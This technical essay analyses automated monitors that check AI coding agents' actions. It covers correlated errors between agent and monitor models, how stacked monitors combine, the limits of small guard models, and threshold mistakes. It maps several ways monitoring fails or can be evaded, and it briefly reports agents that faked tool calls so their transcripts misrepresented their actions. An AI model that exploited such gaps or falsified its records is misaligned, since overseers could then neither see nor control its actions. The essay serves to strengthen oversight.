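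Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five indicators, including the share of harmful behaviour that gets past their monitoring and how much reading the agent's reasoning improves a monitor's detection. In their audit, none of the three leading American developers disclosed all five. Even complete disclosure would describe only the developer's own monitor, so a user who has installed a different one has to repeat the test whenever the agent changes. Because Deep Agents Code uses the agent's model as the default monitor, changing that model under the default setting makes the old results out of date for both the agent and the monitor.

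## Whether a different monitor makes different mistakes

Two monitors with the same recall can protect a user unequally, because they may miss different actions. Suppose the agent proposes the upload because it mistakes the public paste site for an internal one. A monitor trained on much the same text may make the same mistake and allow the upload. A monitor that makes different mistakes might identify the site as public.

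*Preference Leakage* (2025) lists three ways two models can be related. They can be the same model, one can derive from the other (by further training or training on its outputs), or they can belong to the same family, such as different sizes of GPT. By default, Deep Agents Code uses the same model as both agent and monitor, while Claude Code usually pairs two models from the same family.

A model's maker is only a rough guide to which other models share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the same multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

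### Similarity beyond accuracy

Good models agree often simply because they are right. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on another 1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure only the agreement that accuracy doesn't predict. Their measure, CAPA, is

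$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each picks at random using the probabilities it assigns to the options. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies, whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as such independent models would.

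Two independent models that each assign probability 1 to their chosen answer and are 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree on $0.81 + 0.01/3$, or 81.3%, of the questions. If two models with the same confidence and accuracy agree on 90%, their CAPA is about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because the better models were also more similar to the judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

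Kim and colleagues describe how a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. A monitor that shares the agent's misunderstanding would miss a dangerous action in the same way.

### Models judging their own or related work

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as checkers of solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Among the 21 post-trained models, better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The researchers suspect that strong models gain little from checking their own finished solutions because they already check while solving. Qwen3 models, for instance, paused to check their work in 96% of their solutions, so the remaining errors were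 ones they had already missed.

A judge's preference for models in its own family is hard to measure, because those models may simply write better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how much support the same model's answers get from a judge in its own family and from other judges. In all four families tested, support was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from the judge in the same family, even though no judge rated its own answers. Familiarity may explain much of this. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge when the text came from a model in its own family, and adjusting for predictability shrank the effect by 61%.

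The results are mixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every model tested on medical images was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favoured their own answers, but two of the six judged answers from their own model family more harshly than answers from other families.

A monitor from another developer also has to be capable enough to detect the problem. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had the most trouble finding its own errors, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, which suggests that those errors were partly harder to find. A developer who replaces a strong monitor from the agent's model family with a weak one from another family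 may therefore lose more from the drop in capability than they gain from the change of family.

### Whether errors converge as models improve

If the best models increasingly make the same errors, buying the monitor from another company will help less. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in three datasets. When two of their 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random.

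*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports similar results for newer models, which were asked to choose the better of two responses. Errors correlated at 0.56 on average among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, and these models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a leading commercial model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. This is weak evidence for adding a local monitor, because the small models chose correctly only about 66% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. Many of their errors may have been close to random, which would explain the low correlation.

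*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found a different pattern in commonsense questions with a misleading detail. Failures overlapped most among weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, was the least similar to the rest.

A more basic objection is also possible: models may fail together because some questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues to account for each question's estimated difficulty, and most of the excess correlation disappeared or turned slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because of a shared blind spot would look hard. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

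The reason two monitors miss the same actions matters when choosing the second one. If the shared misses come from similar training, a less similar model should catch some of them, but if the actions are just hard to catch, the developer needs a better model or more information in the transcript.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) presents a way to choose models without relying on company names. The method measures how well two models' answers to everyday prompts compress together as computer files, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers compressed poorly together shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

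### From answers to actions

Most of these figures come from questions with a right answer, and it is unclear how far they apply to monitors. An agent that has made no factual error may still upload a file because its training pushes it to finish the task. A related model acting as the monitor doesn't have to finish that task, so it may judge the upload soundly. Similarity between the two models could then matter less for actions than for answers. However, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable agents made more similar trading decisions, so convergence isn't limited to questions with a right answer.

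Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate agents' code patches and computer-use actions, and varied whether the action appeared in a fresh context or as the model's own work in the conversation. In one coding test, AUC fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch made little difference.

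The harness can prevent most of this bias whichever model the user installs, because the bias depends on how the harness presents the action. Codex sends its monitor a compiled transcript in a separate request, which should avoid the worst of the bias. A home-made monitor that asks the agent whether its last step was safe would be very susceptible to it. Testing that monitor on another agent's recorded actions wouldn't reveal the bias, because AUC stayed at 0.99 when the patches came from a different model.

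The developer still can't tell from this how often a particular monitor shares a particular agent's mistakes. To find out, someone has to collect dangerous actions by that agent and run both the old and new monitors on them. This takes many cases, because if the old monitor misses 10%, 200 dangerous actions yield only about 20 misses on which to test whether the new one does better.

### Adding a monitor instead of replacing one

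The monitor settings in Claude Code, Deep Agents Code and Hermes Agent replace one model with another. A harness could instead keep the original monitor, add the user's, and let either deny an action.

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the miss rates of the original and the added monitor, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ their false alarm rates. A dangerous action now runs only if both monitors allow it. Those actions are among the ones the original misses and also among the ones the added monitor misses, so

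$$P(\text{both miss}) \le \min(m_1, m_2).$$

Recall is therefore at least that of the better monitor. The harness blocks a harmless action if either monitor flags it. Adding the two rates counts actions that both flag twice, so the combined false alarm rate $F$ satisfies

$$\max(f_1, f_2) \le F \le f_1 + f_2.$$

Neither result requires the monitors' errors to be independent. If the user adds a model that approves everything, the miss rate stays the same as with the original alone. The maker can therefore keep its promise about misses whatever model the user adds, but if the user can replace the original, the maker can promise only what the worst permitted model achieves.

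Suppose the original monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and the user's misses 30%.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Original monitor alone | 10% |
| User's monitor replaces it | 30% |
| Either may deny, errors independent | 3% |
| Either may deny, errors overlap fully | 10% |
| Original sees only what the user's monitor flags | 30% to 40% |

For a correlation $\rho$ between the monitors' misses, the share that both miss is

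$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between commercial and small open-weight models, which gives 4.0% here. Their average for leading models from different companies was 0.42, which gives 8.8%, so the added monitor would achieve little. These percentages are only illustrative because the correlations come from judging answers.

The guarantee holds only if the original monitor still receives the same input and can still block any action. The setup in the last row of the table doesn't meet this condition. To save money, the harness runs the cheaper monitor on every action and calls the original only when the cheaper one flags an action. A harmful action then runs if either monitor misses it, which is worse than using either monitor alone unless their misses overlap fully.

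Combining monitors' scores can also remove each monitor's veto, meaning its ability to flag a request on its own, though less visibly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs of monitors that detect harmful requests. Averaging the two monitors' rankings, instead of letting either one flag a request, worsened the results for every pair that included Llama Guard 3, because its weak rankings diluted those of the stronger monitor.

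Changing the original monitor's threshold also breaks the guarantee. In the same study, one pair of monitors, each set to a 1% false alarm rate, let through 108 of the 344 requests it should have stopped and raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless requests. Making both monitors more lenient brought the joint false alarm rate back to 1%, but the pair then let through 163 of the 344.

Safeguards can also change one another's input. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences separately and found that 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. When combined, the seven refused 83%. Figures for separate monitors therefore predict the combined result only if adding one monitor does not change the other's input.

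Song (2026) tests the value of a second reviewer in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, fewer than the 96 expected from independent reviewers but well above the 64 that two sessions of Claude found. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from its difference from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight reviewer from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Because the errors were planted, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally.

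Two different monitors can still fail together if the harness gives both the same false record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, during the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. A second monitor from another company would have read the same transcripts.

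### What a second monitor costs

With two monitors, each reviewed action needs two verdicts. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the monitor allowed 713 of the 720 it reviewed, so calling a second monitor only after the first approves would avoid only seven calls. The agent waits for the slower monitor if the harness runs both at once, or for both delays combined if it runs them in turn. If both monitors fail closed, an outage of either one stops the work.

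The larger drawback of adding a second monitor may be that it blocks more harmless work. Suppose ten of the 720 reviewed actions are dangerous, and the original monitor misses one of them and has a false alarm rate of 0.9%. It would block about six harmless actions. Adding a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would raise that to between 36 and 42, and would catch at most one more dangerous action. Users who find this intolerable may write broad "allow" rules that bypass both monitors.

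Adding a monitor also doesn't achieve most of what people want from replacing one, because the original keeps running. It helps users who want more protection than the product offers, such as a company that adds its own check for leaks of customer data, but not a developer who switched monitors to save money.

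## Small and local guard models: test results and use

A developer who wants a monitor that runs on a laptop will probably consider a guard model, a model trained to classify content or actions as allowed or forbidden. Many guard models are small and open-weight, so the developer's code never has to leave the machine. But their makers mostly designed them to moderate chat, and they are far worse at classifying agents' actions.

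The table lists the best-known of these guard models. Most of the sizes and years come from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark. The sizes of IBM's models come from *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model.

| Guard | Maker | Parameters | Date | What it judges against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 1 or 8 billion | 2024 | Fixed categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 2025 | Fixed categories |
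| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 2025 | Fixed categories |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 to 3.3 | IBM | 2 to 8 billion | By December 2025 | Named risks (version 4.1 takes written criteria) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | 2025 | A written policy |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | Mistral | 3.8 billion | August 2026 | A written question |
| PolicyLM-1.7B | Musubi Labs | 1.7 billion | October 2026 | A written policy |

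### Fixed categories and written policies

A guard with fixed categories learns a list of harms in training, such as violence, hate and self-harm, and users can't add to it. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small guard that reads a policy, notes that fixed-category classifiers need retraining to apply a new policy. A policy-reading guard takes the rules as text along with the content. This seems better suited to agents, because the developer can write a rule such as "do not upload source code to public sites". But the guard's performance then depends on what the user writes. OpenAI supplies no default policy with gpt-oss-safeguard, so *AprielGuard* had to write one to test it.

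The guards also take their instructions in different forms. Shieldstral answers one yes-or-no question at a time, and Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0*, recommends a separate call for each policy. PolicyLM scores several categories in one pass. *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* (k33g, 2026) explains that Granite Guardian 3.2 treats the system message, where a harness would normally put its policy, as the name of a risk to look for. It answers "Yes" when it finds that risk, so a harness that took "Yes" as approval would run exactly the actions the guard had flagged. Replacing one guard with another can therefore require changing the harness's code as well as a setting.

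Even with the right format, either kind of guard may be unfit to judge commands. A guard with fixed categories may miss an upload because uploading a script isn't hateful or violent. A guard that reads a policy can check for uploads, but it must still infer from the transcript whether the developer agreed to a particular upload.

### Results on agents' actions

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether guards notice when a tool call doesn't fit its context. They used 180 pairs of agent transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair had the same messages and final action, but in one, the called tool's description lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and AgentDoG (a guard trained on agent transcripts) gave the unsafe transcript the higher score no more often than chance. When the transcripts in a pair differed in openly harmful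 content, the guards scored the harmful one higher more than 70% of the time.

The upload to the paste site is more like the first kind of case, because the command is ordinary and only its context makes it unsafe.

Jiao and Anderson also ran the guards on six benchmarks of agent transcripts. They report macro-F1, the average of one score for unsafe transcripts and one for safe transcripts. The score for unsafe transcripts is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are unsafe. The score for safe transcripts is calculated the same way. The table shows the average macro-F1 over all six benchmarks and the result on one of them, TraceSafe. For the "new" columns, the researchers set a separate threshold for each benchmark. The top row follows from the benchmarks' shares of safe and unsafe transcripts.

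| Guard | Average, shipped threshold | Average, new threshold | TraceSafe, shipped | TraceSafe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that approves everything | 35.7 | – | 34.2 | – |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 54.4 | 34.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52.2 | 60.9 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 65.5 | 44.7 | 52.3 |

At its default threshold, Qwen3Guard did barely better than a monitor that approves everything. On TraceSafe, it caught fewer than 1% of the unsafe transcripts. Training on ag

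ent transcripts helped AgentDoG much more on some benchmarks than on others. The model scored 92.7 on one of the six benchmarks but only 44.7 on TraceSafe.

Jiao and Anderson have a competing guard, TACIT, which reads a model's internal activity instead of its answer. A simple readout of the three guards' internal activity ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, so this activity contained information that the guards' verdicts didn't reflect. But a readout like this is fitted to one model, so a user who replaced that model would need a new readout.

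Other tests gave similar results. *ASEval* (2026) tested two guards on every turn of agents' runs. A run counted as caught if the guard flagged any turn that contained an attack. Qwen3Guard-8B caught between 3.3% and 17.8% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms on 2.7% to 5.2% of harmless conversations. At the low end, it flagged harmful runs about as often as harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 2.7% to 5.6%, with few false alarms. According to Mistral's comparison, the same Qwen3Guard-8B has an F1 score of 88.2 out of 100 on a standard test of harmful chat prompts. The *ASEval* detection rates measure recall, so they aren't directly comparable with that score, but the gap is far too large for the choice of measure to explain.

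Training on the right kind of data helps a great deal. In *BraveGuard* (2026), existing guards classified an average of 38.8% of computer-use runs correctly. After training on such runs, guards reached 82.4%, mostly because they missed fewer unsafe ones. One of them also reached 86.4% on a benchmark in a different format, so it had not just learned the layout of its training data. Although these results come from the makers' test of their own method, they suggest that a small model can be a decent monitor if it is trained for the job, and that the low scores above reflect training more than size.

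### Unfamiliar policies

Policy-reading guards are only useful if they can apply rules they haven't seen before. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The third expressed a similar structure in invented concepts, so a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The model had to name exactly the rules the conversation broke, usually about six. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne and ByteDance, which makes one of the general models in the comparison.

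| Share of exact answers | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

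A monitor doesn't need an exact match, since finding one broken rule is enough to deny an action. But the drop in the second column matters for agents because their policies, such as Claude Code's, depend on exceptions. A guard that can't combine a rule with its exception will either block work that the exception allows or apply the exception to work it doesn't cover.

Asking about one rule at a time recovered most of the performance lost to exceptions. A harness could also ask this way, but it would have to work out which exceptions apply to each rule, a step the researchers had done in advance. It would also make about 29 calls per action instead of one.

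ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for online safety, views gpt-oss-safeguard more favorably. Its chief technology officer calls the model "skillful at understanding different policies" in ROOST's *a new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. This fits the first column of the table, where the guards weren't very far behind GPT-5.5.

Guards with fixed categories hardly respond to a user's policy. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) scores models on "steerability", meaning how faithfully they follow the user's criteria. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.045, while the general-purpose open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.724. Zentropi designed the test and makes a competing guard, but one would expect a gap this large from a model that never learned to follow policies.

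Some guards that accept a policy follow it only loosely. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a hosting company's page on an earlier, smaller PolicyLM, warns that this model decides mostly from the content itself, and that changing a single rule and expecting the verdict to change is "unreliable at this scale". A developer who adds a sentence about paste sites to the policy after a near miss may therefore see no effect, and a fixed rule in the harness would be safer.

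### False alarms

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran guards on 7,232 chat prompts for *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. It worked with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, but says that it did the analysis independently. Some guards caught more of the unsafe prompts but also blocked more of the safe ones, while others did the reverse. One of the three datasets contains 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe ones. Programmers routinely use such words when they kill processes or test for injection attacks, so a guard that flags them would probably interrupt a coding agent often.

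The firm had to write its own policy for the guards that require one. The policy covers weapons, fraud, malware and similar harms, but not deleted files or actions that go beyond what the user asked for. A published score for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore reflects both the guard and one tester's policy, and it may change considerably under another policy. The firm tested only single prompts, and it says future benchmarks should cover tool calls and longer conversations.

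### Other languages

The language a user speaks changes their instructions to an agent, including any consent, much more than it changes the agent's commands. Mistral lists twelve languages for Shieldstral and compares it with other guards on multilingual tests. On one set of prompts, Shieldstral scored 84.6, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 83.0 and Llama Guard 4 scored 62.1. On another, Shieldstral scored 70.3, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 83.9 and Llama Guard 4 scored 43.9. A user who chose between Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B from one multilingual test could easily pick the worse one for their own language.

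*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani, 2026) describes tests at Mozilla.ai in which guards scored answers to refugees and asylum seekers, using the same policies written in English and in Farsi. The scores often differed with the language of the policy. The guards also approved claims they could not check, such as whether a charity exists. A monitor has the same problem when it must decide whether a site belongs to the developer's employer.

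Pakzad and Nissani then gave the judging model a web search tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 4.1 tool calls per run, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano made only 0.2. Verdicts with and without tools agreed 90% of the time, so the searches often made no difference. Still, Codex lets its monitor make read-only checks before it decides, and a small replacement model might hardly use that ability.

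### Long transcripts

PolicyLM-1B accepts at most 2,048 tokens for the policy and content combined. The average SafePyramid case with exceptions takes about 2,800, so it wouldn't fit. The early Codex harness could send its monitor about 20,000 tokens of transcript. The harness could split the transcript, but the piece with the upload command might not include the message in which the developer asked only for a diagnosis.

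Shieldstral accepts longer inputs. Mistral trained it on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and recommends staying within that range, although the model can accept eight times as much. Mistral also warns that very long documents can make the guard less reliable. Jiao and Anderson gave every guard at most 16,384 tokens and kept only the beginning and end of longer transcripts. That would usually preserve the user's request and the latest action, but not consent that the user gave in between.

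### A threshold belongs to one guard

Scores from Shieldstral and PolicyLM-1B don't mean the same thing, even though both are between 0 and 1 and a harness could easily accept either.

Shieldstral produces a single word, "yes" or "no", in answer to a question such as "Is this content unsafe?". The score compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

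If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.30, the score is 0.6. Mistral uses a threshold of 0.5, which flags content when "yes" is more likely than "no".

PolicyLM-1B scores each category in the policy separately, and the highest score determines the result. Its default threshold for user-written policies is 0.115. Its developers say that scores in this mode are compressed into a low range, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss too much.

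Suppose the developer runs Shieldstral with a threshold of 0.5, then switches to PolicyLM-1B without changing the threshold. PolicyLM-1B gives the upload a score of 0.3. Its makers' threshold of 0.115 would flag the upload, but the harness compares 0.3 with 0.5 and allows it. The harness would also allow every other action that scores between 0.115 and 0.5. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but more annoying. With a threshold of 0.115, Shieldstral would block actions even when it gave "no" more than seven times the probability of "yes".

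The threshold may also need to change when the guard stays the same. PolicyLM-1B has a second mode with fixed categories, which ships with a threshold of 0.46. A user who switches from these categories to their own policy needs the lower threshold. Musubi's software checks that the model's weights match the list of thresholds when it loads them. A harness that supports many guards could similarly store a threshold with each model and refuse to run any model without one.

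Even the threshold set by a guard model's maker may not suit an agent. In Jiao and Anderson's tests, changing the threshold alone raised Qwen3Guard's score on TraceSafe from 34.7 to 64.9. The guard already scored unsafe transcripts somewhat higher than safe ones, but almost no unsafe transcripts reached the original threshold.

Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, studied the same problem with six decision models, which return scores for preset answers instead of writing text. The models checked 100 logs from an apartment rental agent for errors, and all six had a default threshold of 0.5. When Husain and Saha chose a threshold for each model, three could reach 80% on both precision and recall. The other three couldn't do so at any threshold, so tuning, like conformal calibration, can't fix a poor guard.

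A threshold can also be stricter about some subjects than others. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compared how strongly decision models favoured restricting requests about China and similar requests about other places. Perplexity's model, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen, scored the requests about China 16 points higher on a 100-point scale. OpenAI's model showed almost no difference. Leybovich's company, Hirundo, offers patched versions of the affected models, so it has an interest in the finding. If the result is right, a developer whose project involves Chinese customers could get more false alarms after changing guards, and would find it hard to guess why.

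### Compression to fit a laptop

Parameters normally take two bytes each, so Shieldstral's 3.8 billion need about 7.6 gigabytes, and the 8 billion in the largest Qwen3Guard need 16. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen cuts these to roughly 2 and 4 gigabytes, but it also rounds each value, which slightly changes the model's scores. Most verdicts should stay the same, but an action that scores close to the threshold can cross it. This is a bigger risk for a guard like PolicyLM-1B, whose scores fall within a narrow range when it applies the user's own policy.

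Mistral's model card lists eight-, five- and four-bit compressed formats and invites users to try the trade-offs themselves, but it gives no accuracy figures for them. Baseten's page recommends the 16-bit version of PolicyLM-1B. Some people do run heavily compressed guards. For example, k33g's tutorial uses a four-bit copy of Granite Guardian.

The developer can measure the effect of compression fairly easily by running the full and compressed guards on the same recorded actions and counting the verdicts that change. Nobody has to label the actions. If none of 299 randomly chosen verdicts change, the developer can be 95% confident that compression changes fewer than 1% of verdicts. But nearly all randomly chosen actions will be harmless, so the developer has to add a good number of dangerous ones to learn how compression affects the verdicts on those.

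### Who decides whether a guard runs

With an open-weight model, the operator (whoever runs the agent) decides whether a guard checks it. The model's developer can publish and recommend a guard but can't make the operator install it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that the guard is available only for self-hosting. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, and doesn't require anyone to run the guard.

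Operators can easily add or remove a guard. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, places a guard in front of an agent as a proxy, which inspects requests without any change to the agent's code. Removing the proxy doesn't require changing the code either. Mozilla.ai offers a tool that gives many guards a common interface, so users can switch between them without having to match formats, but they still have to find out how good the new guard is.

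The operator may also decide what happens when the guard fails. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows developers how to build an application around Shieldstral in which the guard's address, thresholds and outage behaviour are all configuration settings. In Claude Code and Deep Agents Code, the harness itself denies an action if it can't reach the model the user named. The operator of an application like Eisele's can choose a different response, so the guard's maker can no longer promise that the application will fail closed.

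A guard may be running but not receive the text it would need to catch a harmful action. In a tutorial that K33g describes as mainly educational, seven copies of Granite Guardian check each question before it reaches the agent, each for a different type of risk. They receive only the question, not the rest of the conversation or the commands that the agent then writes. A question about a failing script would pass all seven, and nothing in this arrangement would check the upload. Granite Guardian can also examine tool calls, but it checks them for errors and invented details, and the upload command would contain neither.

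Download figures give only a rough idea of how common guards are. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports nearly 36,000 downloads of three Granite Guardian models combined, and one snapshot of Shieldstral's page showed 166 in the previous month. One download can serve thousands of agents, and an automated build may download the same guard every night without anyone using it. We can't calculate from these figures what share of open-weight agents run with a guard.

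### From a benchmark to one laptop

Benchmarks are useful for ruling guards out. If a guard catches 5% of harmful agent runs in a reasonable test, the developer shouldn't rely on it to stop an upload. A good score is weaker evidence, because a guard may do much worse on material unlike its training data. Jiao and Anderson measured this drop with their own guard, whose best version averaged 86.2 across the six benchmarks after training on a portion of each. When they excluded the benchmark being tested from training, the average fell to 65.7, only slightly ahead of AgentDoG's 61.1 on the same transcripts. The second test is more like using the guard on a developer's own project, which it hasn't been trained on either.

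Many of these tests also have the guard judge finished transcripts, whereas a monitor has to decide before an action runs. *ASEval* points out that a guard can flag an attack too late to prevent the harm.

Practical advice on choosing a guard therefore tends to start from the user's own material. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) recommends asking how accurate a model is on the user's own policy, what it costs at the user's scale, how fast it is and how easily the user can steer it. The guide also covers setups in which a small guard passes some cases to a larger model. ROOST published it with Musubi, which makes one of the guards users might choose. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) likewise considers cost and delay alongside safety when it compares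 decision models with Red Hat's own guardrails. The three are engineers at Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI systems.

ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) announced a workshop in which participants would run their own rules through several open models, using three to five examples each. This can quickly show that a guard ignores a rule or expects a different format, but it can't establish that the guard is reliable. Even if all five examples are dangerous actions and the guard catches every one, the developer can be 95% confident only that its recall is above about 55%.

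## The case for vendor-held and for user-held monitoring

The product's maker chooses and runs a vendor-held monitor, while the user chooses and runs a user-held one. One reason to leave the monitor to the maker is that a developer who has tried a new monitor on five examples still knows very little about it. Most of the field data comes from companies that sell vendor-held monitors.

### Users relax oversight that gets in their way

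People who can loosen a safeguard often do so once it slows them down. Trębacz and colleagues saw OpenAI's own staff, who presumably understand the risks, switch to Full Access mode and set broad Python rules. With Auto-review, sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, while the monitor did so three times. By late April 2026, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the tokens that the Codex desktop app used inside OpenAI.

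A monitor that approved everything would eliminate stops, so fewer stops don't prove that a monitor is safe. But they do remove the reason for the workarounds. Trębacz and colleagues don't report whether the people with broad Python rules then deleted those rules.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of users had hand-made shell rules in June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. These figures are fairly solid because they are based on what people did. However, the 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command, so it overstates how many people have given up on oversight.

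Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers compared people directly with the monitor. Readers can calculate from the published totals how often both failed on the same dangerous command.

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the monitor could each have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the monitor alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands may have looked harmless to both. Even a fairly poor monitor would have stopped more commands than the testers did, so the experiment is much better evidence for having a monitor than for letting the vendor choose it.

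Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because users chose whether to approve actions manually or use the monitor. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that did production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is riskier.

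Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents and has a monitor called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats using Auto-review interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen blocks on roughly 40% of actions, and their staff would understandably look for a way round them. These percentages can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. We also can't compare Cursor's 4% with OpenAI's 1%, because each product sends a different mix of actions to its monitor. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions their monitor catches.

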